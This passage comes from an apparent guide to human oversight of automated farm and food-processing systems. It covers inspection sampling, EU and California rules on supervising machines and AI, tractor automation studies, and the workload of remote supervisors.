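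Hiding the first inspector's answer from the second helps. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched simulated mammograms for a rare letter E. When neither member of a pair saw the other's marks, pairs found 71% of the targets, against 40% for people working alone. Two independent searchers who each found 40% would together have found about 64%. The pairs did better because their members each found slightly more than people working alone, which may be chance. Based on the members' own scores, independent errors would have given about 73%, so their errors were close to independent. In a second experiment, the second inspectors saw the first ones' marks and searched for less time, though pairs still found more targets than individuals. A camera and an inspector looking at real carcasses may well share more errors than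 these pairs of people, who were looking for letters in artificial noise.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) treats independence as an ideal in which neither the person nor the algorithm sees the other's output before deciding. A plant can get closer to this by having operators record their own decision before the system's answer appears, as the EDPS suggests, if the work allows time. This won't help with hard cases or when the operator and the system rely on the same evidence.

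### Random checks of unflagged items

Few plants can examine everything twice, but they can re-examine a random sample of what the machine passed. Suppose a plant re-inspects one passed carcass in 20 and finds four diseased ones in a year. If the inspector recognises 80% of diseased carcasses, the sample contained about five, so the machine passed about 100 in all. Adding the 900 it flagged correctly gives about 1,000 diseased carcasses, so its miss rate was about 10%. An estimate based on four cases is rough, and the section on training and testing covers how large a sample needs to be.

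The estimate is also too low if the inspector tends to miss what the machine misses. At a 60% miss rate, she would find only two diseased carcasses, and the plant would estimate that the machine missed 50 instead of 100. The plant therefore has reason to examine the sample more thoroughly than usual, for instance with a laboratory test.

Inspectors have to choose carcasses at random, because they can't estimate the overall error rate from the odd-looking ones. EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where risks are high or the system is unsure, which is sensible as long as the plant excludes those extra checks from the estimate or weights them properly. EDPS also warns that sampling finds errors after the decisions have taken effect and leaves the unsampled cases uncorrected. In the example, sampling catches four carcasses out of 100. Random checks show whether the machine needs fixing, but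 they can't replace approval where a single miss could make many people ill.

### When a human check only shifts the blame

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that most research shows people can't reliably catch algorithms' mistakes. He says that requiring them to do so creates a false sense of security and lets vendors and policymakers escape responsibility for the harm algorithms cause. Madeleine Elish, whom the EDPS quotes, calls the person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the impact to protect the driver. Here, the person protects the technology by taking the blame.

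Farmers risk being blamed for errors in automated advice because many companies may contribute to a single recommendation. *Artificial intelligence in farming* (Gardezi, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) discusses software that recommends how much fungicide to use on fresh produce and when. Residues at harvest also depend on whether the farmer follows the advice on time, and existing contracts don't establish who is responsible for errors. Requiring the farmer to press "approve" before each treatment would make it easier to blame her without making the produce safer.

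Defenders of oversight can reply that many of these checks could not have worked. To check a decision properly, a person needs authority, time and independent evidence. EDPS describes Polish employment advisers who could officially override an algorithm that sorted job seekers, but who had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines. Some managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides.

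Sarah Sterz and colleagues give a fuller list in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), arguing that oversight is effective if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) explains these as being able to influence the system, knowing enough about it and the situation, acting autonomously while staying attentive, and intending to do the job well. These conditions can be put as practical questions about the manager who releases heated milk.

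| The overseer needs | What this means for a heated batch | A sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | She can hold the batch, and nobody penalises her for it | She has to ask the sales manager first |
| Time | She can read the record and wait for the test | The tanker is already loading |
| Independent evidence | She has a calibrated thermometer reading or an enzyme test | She sees only the control screen |
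| Knowledge | She knows what a failed batch looks like and what to do next | She has never seen an example of one |
| Attention | She has no other job during the review | She approves batches while running the filler |
| A reason to care | Her employer rewards finding faults | Her bonus depends on litres shipped |

A manager can calculate how many reviewers a plant needs. A reviewer who takes 40 seconds per item can judge 90 an hour. If the machine flags 300 items an hour, the plant needs either four reviewers or a system that flags fewer items.

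The reply is more convincing in food production than in the government offices Green wrote about, because a farmer can examine the cow and a plant can test the milk, while an official may never learn whether a decision about someone's future was right. But the objection still holds wherever an employer gains from a nominal check and nobody makes the employer pay for a real one. If a plant can't meet the conditions in the table, and the law doesn't require the check, the plant would do better to drop the check, acknowledge that the machine decides alone, and test the machine accordingly.

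IMDA suggests detecting rubber-stamping by tracking how often people override the system and how quickly they respond. To interpret the override rate, a manager also needs to know how often the system is wrong. EDPS cites an audit in which Spanish police followed a domestic-violence risk tool in 95% of cases, which is worrying if the tool is right 80% of the time but much less so if it is right 95% of the time. On the dairy farm with a PPV of 25%, a farmer who examines every flagged cow should dismiss about three alerts in four. If she dismisses only one in 20, she is treating many healthy cows.

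## What the law requires of the person in charge

The last step in placing checks is to add any that the law requires. The rules in this section come from the European Union and California. Animal welfare law applies to the farmer, machinery law applies mostly to the manufacturer, and the EU's AI Act divides duties between the provider, which supplies a system, and the deployer, which uses it at work. A farmer who buys a compliant robot still has legal duties of her own. Later sections on processing plants cover US rules on slaughter inspection and food safety plans.

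### Daily checks on equipment that animals depend on

The European Union's *Council Directive 98/58/EC* (1998) sets minimum standards for keeping farm animals. Under its annex, someone must inspect all automated or mechanical equipment essential for the animals' health and well-being at least once a day. Anyone who finds a defect must fix it immediately or, if that is impossible, protect the animals in another way.

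A directive binds governments, so the farmer's duty comes from her country's law. Countries had until the end of 1999 to pass that law, and they may set stricter rules, according to the European Parliament's *Protection of animals kept for farming purposes*. The duty falls on the owner or keeper. The directive, as reproduced in EU Monitor's *Directive 1998/58* (1998), defines this as anyone responsible for or in charge of the animals, even temporarily, which includes a relief worker who looks after the herd for a weekend.

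A milking robot almost certainly counts as essential, because a cow that goes unmilked is soon in pain. In the earlier worked example, the cheapest interval between checks was about seven days. A farmer in the EU can't use that interval for the robot as a whole, however reliable it is, but she can still use the calculation to decide which extra checks are worth making.

The directive doesn't define an inspection, and its drafters did not have phone apps in mind. A farmer who checks the robot's status on her phone sees only the robot's own data, so she won't notice a worn brush or an inaccurate sensor. The safer interpretation is that she must inspect the machine in person. The annex also requires a daily inspection of animals whose welfare depends on frequent human attention. Collar alerts are a doubtful substitute for this inspection because they leave out ill cows that the software missed.

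The directive is stricter about artificial ventilation. If the animals depend on the fans, the farm must have a backup that supplies enough fresh air and an alarm that warns of a breakdown. Someone must test the alarm regularly, though the directive doesn't specify how often. An alarm that runs on the same power supply as the fans may fail with them, so a useful test is to cut that supply briefly, with someone standing by, and see whether the warning reaches the person on duty.

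### Supervising a driverless machine in the EU

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, will apply from 20 January 2027. It defines a supervisor as the person responsible for supervising autonomous mobile machinery and requires such machinery to have a supervisory function "where relevant". *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, by CEMA, the association of European farm machinery makers, describes this requirement as the possibility of having a supervisor.

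The supervisory function lets the supervisor monitor the machine remotely without watching it constantly, so she may do other work between alerts. The machine must send her enough information for "a complete and accurate view" of its operation, movement and position, and must alert her to any dangerous or unforeseen situation that requires her to intervene. She can order it to stop, start, or move to a safe position and state. The machine must accept these commands only when she can see its movement and working area, directly or by camera, and the protective devices are operational. It must not be able to run unless the supervisory function is active.

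The manufacturer can't rely on the supervisor to prevent a collision. The control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even while she is giving orders. Depending on the risk assessment, the machine must work inside an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around it, detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby, or both. This is sensible because a remote supervisor may react too late, as the previous section showed. The Regulation is looser about restarting than that section recommended. It allows a machine in automatic mode to restart without a person if this creates no hazard.

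Manufacturers must also reduce fatigue and stress for operators by, among other things, "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which is the kind of work examined in the research into long watches. A supervisor who has to watch eight camera feeds all afternoon has grounds to ask the manufacturer how the design meets this requirement.

If a machine has some autonomy and its software can change its own behaviour, the Machinery Regulation also requires data on its safety decisions to be recorded and kept for a year. A log of interventions and new versions of the safety software must cover five years. These records are only for national authorities to check whether the machine complies, so a farmer who wants to show how she supervised it needs to keep her own.

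The Regulation has two large gaps for farmers. It does not apply to tractors covered by the EU's separate tractor law, Regulation 167/2013, but it does apply to machinery mounted on them. A purpose-built weeding robot may therefore come under different rules from a conventional tractor that does the same job without a driver. Dealers may also keep selling machines that manufacturers placed on the market under the old directive before 20 January 2027, so a robot bought in 2027 may not have the new supervisory function.

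### The ISO 18497 standard

The Machinery Regulation sets aims, and engineers use standards to work out how to meet them. The main standard for partly automated, semi-autonomous and autonomous farm machinery is ISO 18497. The International Organization for Standardization revised it in 2024 and divided it into four parts, which cover general design principles, obstacle protection, autonomous operating zones, and ways to verify that the safety measures work.

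On a partly automated machine, such as a tractor that steers itself with a driver in the cab, a person still watches for hazards. The designer must make clear to that person what the machine is controlling and let them take over. On a fully autonomous machine, the designer must replace human monitoring with an obstacle protection system, a controlled operating zone or both. The designer must also give the machine a safe state to enter when something fails, and test all these measures in the conditions where the machine is meant to work.

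The standard is written for designers, and following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. In the EU, following a standard gives a manufacturer a legal presumption of compliance with a law only if the European Commission has published a reference to the standard for that law. The 2018 edition excluded public roads and machinery for barns and farmyards, so a certificate for field work wouldn't have covered a feeding robot. A buyer should ask the manufacturer which parts and edition it used, and ask for the obstacle test results. The most useful result for a farm is whether the machine stopped for a person crouching in a crop as tall as the farm's own.

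### California's operator rule

Section 3441(b) of California's workplace safety orders requires all self-propelled farm equipment moving under its own power to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls", as the California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board quotes it. The operator may be elsewhere on the vehicle if the necessary controls are within reach there. The rule dates from 1977, according to Hampton of the California Farm Bureau. Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback* explains that the rule was meant to prevent rollovers and stop drivers from jumping off moving machines, which had killed or injured field workers.

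Manufacturers have repeatedly tried to change the rule. The Association of Equipment Manufacturers petitioned first, without success. Monarch Tractor, a California maker of electric tractors, then asked for an exception with conditions based on those of its existing experimental permit. The board refused the request in June 2022 by four votes to three (Precision Farming Dealer, 2022).

Manufacturers and growers argue that the rule is outdated and ambiguous, and that driverless machines would reduce emissions and make work safer. According to Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Flash Report*, the basic safety argument is that fewer workers in the field means fewer injuries, including heat illness. Equipment dealers added in 2022 that the technology had proven reliable and that the EU was considering letting manufacturers certify their own autonomous machines. The EU was ultimately less permissive, and its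 Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety functions that rely on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour".

Worker representatives doubt that the machines will be safe around people. Agri-Pulse's *Driverless tractors stoke fear mongering at Cal/OSHA* lists concerns that board members relayed at a later hearing, such as a tractor losing its connection and crushing a worker, a broken sensor, hackers, eight tractors stopping at once for unknown reasons, and an operator needing a bathroom break. They also complained that manufacturers had no California data on worker safety. In 2022 several board members objected that Monarch's year-long trial had left out farmworker unions. "You have to have representative workers involved in this at some point," the board's chair, David Thomas, said in Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board blocks driverless tractors in California*.

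The growers' argument about injuries is good for empty fields but much weaker for the use proposed in the first petition, where machines would work close to people. Safety there depends on how often the sensors miss someone, and the board was right to ask for data on that. Engineering can address some of the other worries. The EU's rules, for example, require that a lost connection create no hazard. An operator at the controls is also an imperfect safeguard, because people who watch reliable machines stop watching closely. A fair trial would compare driverless tractors with tractors whose drivers are as distracted as they would be in normal work, and would count near misses, because serious injuries are too rare to compare over a year.

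In 2024 California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, dropped its opposition to autonomous farm vehicles, and the Cal/OSHA board set up an advisory committee, according to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board to reconsider driverless tractor ban*. Cal/OSHA says farms may use driverless tractors only if no workers are in the zone of danger. It later proposed conditions for wider use. Cal-OSHA Reporter objected that farm businesses in other states already use equipment far beyond the proposed limits.

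According to Agri-Pulse's account of the resulting dispute, the operator rule still hindered the use of fully autonomous machines. Unless the board has since changed section 3441(b), a California grower needs an operator on any self-propelled machine that works near people. A grower who runs one without an operator should be able to show that nobody was in its path.

### When the AI Act requires human oversight

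Article 14 of the AI Act is the EU's most detailed rule on human oversight, but it applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text with this summer's changes. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to do so must be able to:

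- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state

Article 26 adds that the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time for each decision or requires evidence from outside the system. A provider might try to meet the provision on automation bias with a warning in the manual, but this would do little against the strong form of the bias described earlier.

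A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is for its use to be listed in Annex III, alongside uses such as hiring, education and policing. The list includes managing workers but not farming or food production. Software that rates packers' performance or allocates their tasks according to their behaviour is therefore high-risk, even if the software that grades the fruit they pack is not.

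The second way requires the AI to be a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law must also require an outside body to assess the product. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on machinery and pressure equipment, but no food hygiene law.

| System | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Collar that flags ill cows | No | No outside assessment for safety |
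| Software that recommends fertiliser doses | No | Not a listed use or a safety component |
| Camera that grades fruit | No | Quality control unrelated to safety |
| AI that controls a pasteuriser | Usually not | Food hygiene law is not in Annex I |
| Camera that stops a driverless weeder for people | Probably, if it uses self-evolving machine learning | Safety component that needs outside assessment |
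| Software that rates packers' performance | Yes | Listed in Annex III |

A fault in the pasteuriser's controls could make many people ill, but the Act will usually not require human oversight of it. The plant's duty to check it comes from food law instead. It is uncertain whether the Act requires oversight of the weeder, because the Machinery Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Many cameras use a network that stops learning before the manufacturer sells it, and lawyers can argue about whether such a network is self-evolving.

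### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for safety components and products under Annex I. A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A plant that buys worker-rating software in 2028 may therefore get an older model that was not designed to meet Article 14.

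The Omnibus also narrowed the meaning of a safety component. AI used only for convenience, performance optimisation or quality control unrelated to safety no longer qualifies, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety does. If a product needs an outside assessment only because of radio interference, that assessment doesn't count towards classifying its AI as high-risk. This helps makers of cow collars, because the collars are radio equipment.

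The Omnibus changed the rules most for machinery, by moving the Machinery Regulation to the part of Annex I where most of the AI Act, including Article 14, does not apply directly. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a manufacturer should therefore not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Tractors were already in that part of the annex.

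The amendment, quoted in full in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, lists the parts of the AI Act that the Commission has to carry over into the matching requirements. The list includes Article 14, so the maker of a high-risk weeding robot will have to design it for effective oversight. But it leaves out Article 26, so no rule in the AI Act will require the farm to put a competent person in charge of the robot. For farms with employees, that duty will have to come from workplace safety law.

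The Act's AI literacy duty also covers ordinary farm AI. Providers and deployers must take measures to support the skills and knowledge their staff need to use AI sensibly. The original text required them to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy as far as they could, but since the Omnibus they don't have to guarantee any particular level for any individual. A dairy business that uses AI collars on its cows could probably comply by showing its workers what the alerts mean and how often they are wrong.

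### Satellite checks of farm subsidies

Some automated decisions are about the farmer. Since 2023, Regulation (EU) 2021/2116 has required every member state to run an area monitoring system. The system uses images from the EU's Sentinel satellites, or equivalent data, to check what farmers do on land for which they claim subsidies. For example, if a farmer claims a payment for a meadow that she must mow by the end of July, software tracks the meadow's greenness through the summer to detect the sudden drop that mowing causes.

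If the images support the claim, the agency can usually pay without anyone looking at the parcel. A person typically gets involved when the images contradict the claim or are inconclusive, for example because clouds block the view or the strip of land is too narrow for the satellite's pixels. An official may then examine sharper images, ask the farmer for a geotagged photograph, or visit the field. Member states can also tell farmers about a problem early enough for them to correct their applications.

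The photograph or visit provides evidence independent of the satellite data, but these follow-ups mostly find claims that the software wrongly flagged. A farmer has no reason to complain when the software wrongly passes an unmown meadow. Member states must therefore assess the quality of the whole system every year, which serves the same purpose as re-inspecting a sample of the carcasses that a machine has passed.

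Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation may also protect a farmer who loses money. It generally bars decisions that significantly affect a person if they are based solely on automated processing. It protects individuals, not companies, and has exceptions, including one for decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A farmer who disagrees with a result should ask whether an official looked at the parcel and, if not, use the agency's appeal procedure.

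### Duties and evidence

The table marks a record "required" if the law demands it. The person in charge would need the other records to show that she had done her duty.

| Duty | Person responsible | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect essential animal equipment daily (EU) | Owner or keeper | Dated checklist with defects and repairs |
| Provide backup ventilation and test the alarm (EU) | Owner or keeper | Date of each test and who received the warning |
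| Inspect dependent animals daily (EU) | Owner or keeper | Medicine treatments and deaths, for three years (required) |
| Provide a supervisory function where relevant (EU, from 20 January 2027) | Manufacturer | Declaration of conformity and instructions (required); the farm's own log of alerts and stops |
| Record safety decisions and software changes (EU, from 20 January 2027) | Manufacturer | Decision data for one year and software log for five (required) |
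| Keep an operator at the controls (California) | Employer | Operator's name for each run; for a driverless run, proof that the area was clear |
| Oversee high-risk AI in Annex III (EU, from 2 December 2027) | Provider for the design, deployer for the staff | System logs for at least six months (required); overseer's name, training and authority |
| Support AI literacy (EU) | Provider and deployer | Date and content of training |
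| Claim area subsidies correctly (EU) | Farmer who claims | Location-tagged photographs, seed invoices and field records |

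## Supervising tractors and other field machines

Most automated tractors still have a driver in the cab. Automatic steering frees the driver to watch the implement behind the tractor, which may also be partly automated. A remote supervisor monitors machines on a screen, often several at once. Researchers have studied both jobs mostly in simulators, and much of the work comes from one laboratory at the University of Manitoba in Canada.

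### Drivers in the cab

An air seeder blows seed and fertiliser through tubes into the soil. While driving, its operator has to keep the application rates, fan speed and working depth within range, watch the hoppers and clear blockages. Bashiri and Mann (2015), in *Impact of Automation on Drivers' Performance in Agricultural Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, tested how much automation helps. Thirty students aged 18 to 25, who had driven tractors for nearly eight years on average, sat in a real tractor cab in front of a curved screen. Half steered by hand and half used automatic steering. Each student drove for 12 minutes with no support for the seeder and 12 minutes at each of four levels of support, which match the four stages of automation described earlier. The simulator introduced seeder faults at random times.

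| Level of support | What the computer did | Mean errors per driver | Mean reaction time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.63 | 2.04 |
| Acquiring information | Highlighted the faulty reading | 1.30 | 2.25 |
| Analysing it | Displayed a message naming the problem | 1.13 | 1.58 |
| Choosing an action | Displayed the correction to make | 1.10 | 1.46 |
| Carrying it out | Made the correction and reported it | 0.03 | 0.66 |

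Drivers made significantly more errors at the three middle levels than with no support. Bashiri and Mann write in their abstract that reaction time and errors both decreased as automation increased, but for errors this is true only if one compares the top and bottom rows. The figures in the bottom row are also a poor measure of human performance, because the computer was making the corrections and the 0.66 seconds was mostly its own delay.

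It is unclear why drivers made more errors at the middle levels. Bashiri and Mann suggest that differences between students were the main cause, because some made many errors and others made none. But every student drove at all five levels, so a careless student should have raised the average at each one. Chance may have contributed, since the difference between no support and highlighting was only about 20 errors among 30 people. Of the 126 errors in the study, 58 were adjustments in the wrong direction, and drivers didn't make significantly fewer of these when the computer displayed the right correction. Perhaps some drivers reacted to the prompt without reading it.

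Steering mode had no significant effect on reaction time or total errors, although drivers with automatic steering missed or mistimed fewer adjustments. Steering mode mattered most when the computer identified the problem but left the driver to work out the correction. In that condition, drivers steering by hand averaged 1.8 errors and those with automatic steering averaged 0.47. A message that needs some thought may be more useful to a driver who isn't also steering.

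The study can't show complacency, because the automation apparently never failed. Bashiri and Mann describe faults in the seeder but none in the support system. *Heart Rate Variability in Response to Task Automation in Agricultural Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Bashiri and Mann, 2014), a paper on the same drivers, explains that a flashing box appeared as soon as a reading left its range. A driver who stopped looking at the gauges and waited for the box would have done just as well. The drivers also spent only 12 minutes at each level, while complacency in the 1993 flight-simulator experiments appeared after about 20. A better test would let the system work perfectly for an hour or two and then leave one blocked tube unflagged.

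Bashiri (2015), in *Effects of task automation on the mental workload and situation awareness*, found that the drivers' situation awareness, or what they knew about the state of the machine, rose with each level of support until the computer took over the corrections. It then fell to about where it had been with no support. Average workload was 18% lower at this highest level. The result partly supports the lumberjack model, but the fall in awareness came a stage later than in the pooled experiments, where problems were most likely once automation began choosing actions.

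Drivers were best informed when the computer recommended a correction, but they made the fewest errors when it made the correction itself. For small, frequent adjustments, full automation is probably the better choice if the driver also stops occasionally to dig behind the seeder and measure the seed's depth. That check doesn't depend on the seeder's sensors, and it restores some of the knowledge the driver loses with full automation.

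Bashiri and Mann also tried to measure workload from heart rate. Only five of 15 measures changed with the level of support, with one suggesting that more support increased workload and another that it reduced it. Heart monitoring is therefore a poor way to tell whether a driver has too much to do.

### Losing the view from the cab

A driver watches more than the ground ahead. Edet and Mann (2020), in *Visual Information Requirements for Remotely Supervised Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, observed a sprayer operator at work and found that he looked at nine different zones and spent 39% of his time looking ahead. On a machine without a driver, obstacle detection can take over part of that forward view, but something also has to replace what he learned from the other eight zones and from the sound and feel of the machine.

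Manitoba studies disagree about how much live video helps remote supervisors. *Determining the importance of real-time visual information* concludes that video matters less than indicators. Its participants supervised a simulated machine and by the end were spending about 70% of their time on the indicators. Nunoo (2025), in *Assessment of Interface for Remote Supervision of Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, found a clear benefit from video. Twenty people with no farming experience supervised a simulated sprayer in two ten-minute trials, one with added camera views of both spray booms. Each trial contained eight faults, such as a blocked nozzle or a boom at the wrong height. Participants answered correctly 94% of the time with the boom cameras and 79% without them.

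The two findings are compatible, because a supervisor may look at the video only briefly and still need it to settle a doubtful case. But Nunoo's evidence is weaker than it looks, because the statistical test treated 320 answers as independent when only 20 people gave them. Nunoo also concludes that video made responses faster, but participants took about three seconds with or without it, and were slightly slower with it.

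Those three seconds are close to a best case, because a fault occurred every 75 seconds on average and participants had nothing else to do. A supervisor who has gone two hours without an alert, or who is dealing with another machine, will take longer. The signal may also arrive late. Nunoo cites measurements by Green and colleagues showing that the delay in wireless video increased markedly with picture resolution. Three-quarters of Nunoo's participants said they would prefer to call up video when they needed it, which would also suit farms with a weak mobile signal.

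The type of warning can affect response time too. In *Perception of bimodal warning cues during remote supervision of autonomous agricultural machines*, Ezeagba, Glazebrook and Mann (2025) gave 25 people warnings that combined a visual signal with either sound or touch. In a quiet room, people responded faster to the warnings with touch, but tractor noise removed the difference. The section on displays and alarms covers how to design warnings.

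### Setting the machine's limits

Remote supervision starts with the machine's operational design domain. Felske, Redenius and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*, point out that farming has no standard way of writing one. (Felske and Redenius work for CLAAS, a German maker of farm machinery.) Methods used for road vehicles don't transfer easily, because a farm machine changes its surroundings as it works. A combine harvester, for example, might enter a crop 70 cm high and leave 20 cm of stubble.

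Felske and colleagues consider a hypothetical tractor that cultivates stubble fields at any hour. At first, its domain covers fields anywhere in Europe, with stubble up to 15 cm high and no rain, snow or hail. They then test the domain against imagined scenes, including a pedestrian crossing a snowy field, a very tall person half hidden by crop residue, and work in dense fog. Whenever the tractor might not handle a scene, they narrow the domain. The final domain covers only German fields that slope no more than 10%, excludes snow and frozen ground, limits how poor visibility can be, and allows one tractor model and one implement.

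Felske and colleagues also exclude people two metres tall or more from the operating domain, because the hypothetical software might classify them as trees. A farmer can postpone a job when it rains, but she can't control the height of people who walk into her field. Excluding a hazard from the domain protects people only if someone can notice it and keep the machine away. Otherwise the hazard remains, and the farmer may be blamed. ASAM OpenODD, the road-vehicle standard that Felske and colleagues adapt, makes operators responsible for using a system only within its domain.

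A buyer should therefore ask, for each of the manufacturer's limits, who would notice if conditions went outside it. For the hypothetical tractor, the answers might be as follows.

| Limit | Who would notice | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| No rain, snow or hail | The machine, if it has a sensor; otherwise the supervisor, from weather radar | Stop until it clears |
| Slope up to 10% | Whoever maps the field | Leave out the steep part |
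| No snow or frozen ground | Whoever visits the field beforehand | Postpone the job |
| Stubble up to 15 cm | Whoever visits the field beforehand | Cut it shorter or use a driver |
| Nobody two metres tall or more | Probably no one | Keep everyone out, or use a driver |

### One job from start to finish

Suppose a farmer wants a driverless tractor to cultivate a stubble field overnight. That afternoon, she checks the forecast, field map and implement against the tractor's operating limits. If showers are likely at three in the morning and those limits exclude rain, she sets the job to end before then.

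Next, someone has to go to the field and check that it is clear by driving round the edge, looking for people, livestock, vehicles and anything else that has appeared since the farm mapped it, and closing the gates. Workers and neighbours who might cross the field need to know that a machine will be running. The check deals with obstacles that are already there, but it becomes less useful as the night goes on because someone can walk in five minutes later. The tractor has to detect anything that arrives after the check.

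Farmers in Australia can start from Grain Producers Australia's *Code of Practice Agricultural Mobile Field Machinery with Autonomous Functions in Australia* (2021) when they write their procedures. According to GroundCover's *Autonomous agriculture just a step away*, the code includes guidance on developing, carrying out and evaluating safe work procedures. The British equivalent is BSI's *Use of autonomous mobile machinery in agriculture and horticulture. Code of practice* (2023).

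The tractor should start only after the person who cleared the field has told the supervisor they are out of it. In TechRadar's *The rise of the autonomous farm*, a John Deere employee describes what the company sees as the next stage, in which the farmer starts the job from an app, can watch live video and change the speed, and receives a notification if the system detects an obstacle, poor-quality work or a mechanical fault. It is sensible to keep someone at the field for the first pass to measure the working depth and test the remote stop.

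Alerts differ in urgency, so the supervisor shouldn't have to take them in the order they arrive. A possible injury comes first, then a stopped machine, then a warning that can wait. Software can do some of the sorting. *Distributed Multi-Level Supervision to Effectively Monitor the Operations of a Fleet* (Conesa-Muñoz, Gonzalez-de-Soto and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that analyses sensor data from all the vehicles in a fleet and notifies the user of failures and potentially dangerous situations. The farm also has to decide who gets the alert if the supervisor doesn't answer within a couple of minutes, and check that the alert will reach that person. Growers in a 2024 Australian survey named limited connectivity and uncertainty about safety responsibilities among the drawbacks of automation (Trade Farm Machinery, 2025).

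When a tractor stops for an obstacle, the supervisor looks at a camera image and decides whether the tractor can continue. The image usually comes from the same cameras that triggered the stop, so it isn't fully independent evidence. Both the supervisor and the software could miss someone crouching beside a wheel, out of the cameras' view.

She will also see very few people among many harmless objects. Suppose that four tractors make 48 obstacle stops in a shift and that one stop in 500 is for a person. She would see a person about once in ten shifts, and the other stops would be for things like birds, plastic bags and clouds of dust. The research on searching for rare targets showed that people miss more of them in these conditions. It helps to have a strict rule that she restarts the tractor only if she can name the object and see that it has gone or is harmless, and otherwise sends someone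 to check.

Whoever goes out to a stopped tractor should switch off remote starting at the machine before reaching under it, so that the supervisor can't restart it while they are clearing a blockage. The same person should give the all-clear. If the farm has nobody to send at night, the tractor can wait until daylight, which loses some working time but puts nobody at risk.

### The U.S. Sugar fleet

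In May 2026 the Florida company U.S. Sugar announced five driverless John Deere tractors that work in its sugarcane fields 24 hours a day, seven days a week. According to Power Progress' *Sugar producer deploys autonomous tractor fleet* (2026), Autonomous Solutions Inc. (ASI) supplied the control system, and a single operator at a central command station will oversee several tractors at once. U.S. Sugar says this is the largest commercial use of autonomous tractors in the American sugar industry. It expects to extend the technology to all of its 255,000 acres over the next decade.

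All these statements come from the companies involved. U.S. Sugar expects better accuracy, higher production and greater reliability, and ASI's chief executive says that autonomy helps farmers improve safety. Power Progress doesn't report how often the tractors stop, how often the operator intervenes, whether there have been any accidents or how many tractors each operator supervises. U.S. Sugar probably has these figures, because it spent 18 months on research and development, including a pilot on its own land.

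Large, private sugarcane fields are a good place to start, since the company controls who enters them and can afford a permanent control room. A family farm would find a control room harder to afford, because staffing one position around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time workers.

The cost of supervision largely determines whether driverless machines are profitable. Maritan, Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues found in *Economically optimal farmer supervision of crop robots* (2022) that autonomous farming can reduce costs, but often costs more than conventional farming if the law requires constant on-site supervision. They also found cases where more supervision increased profit even though no law required it. The most profitable level of supervision ranged from 13% to 85% across four modelled scenarios.

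Having one person supervise several machines spreads the cost of supervision. Nunoo cites orchard tests by Moorehead and colleagues in which semi-autonomous tractors raised productivity by 30% compared with manual driving, partly because they ran without breaks. A person still had to assign tasks and solve problems that the automation couldn't.

### How many machines one person can supervise

The limit depends on how often the machines call for help and how long each call takes. Suppose that each machine calls three times an hour and a call takes four minutes on average, so that the supervisor can handle 15 calls an hour. If calls arrive at random, vary randomly in length (following what statisticians call an exponential distribution) and wait in a single queue, the mean wait before she starts on a call is

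W = ρ × s / (1 − ρ)

where s is the mean length of a call and ρ is the share of her time that calls take up. Each machine needs 12 minutes of her time an hour, so ρ is 0.6 with three machines and 0.8 with four. The mean wait is 0.6 × 4 / 0.4, or 6 minutes, with three machines and 16 minutes with four. With five, the calls would fill every minute of her hour. Because they arrive at random, she will sometimes have none to answer, and she can never make up that lost time. The queue therefore grows without limit.

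This formula assumes that a waiting machine keeps working and can call again, as it might after warning that a hopper is low. A machine that has stopped for an obstacle makes no more calls until she restarts it, so the queue can't grow beyond the size of the fleet. The table compares the two cases.

| Machines | Mean wait if they keep working | Mean wait if they stop | Machines working on average if they stop |
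|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 minutes | 0.7 minutes | 1.6 |
| 3 | 6 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 2.4 |
| 4 | 16 minutes | 2.6 minutes | 3.0 |
| 5 | No limit | 4.0 minutes | 3.6 |
| 8 | No limit | 10.4 minutes | 4.6 |

A farm that stops its machines while they wait for the supervisor gets shorter queues but loses work. Going from five machines to eight adds only about one machine's worth of work, because two more stand idle on average. One supervisor can keep no more than five machines working on average, however many the farm buys.

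Some calls also wait much longer than the average. With four machines that keep working, nearly one call in five waits more than half an hour. Real calls may also cluster more than random ones, because a shower or dust cloud crossing the farm may stop all the machines within minutes of each other.

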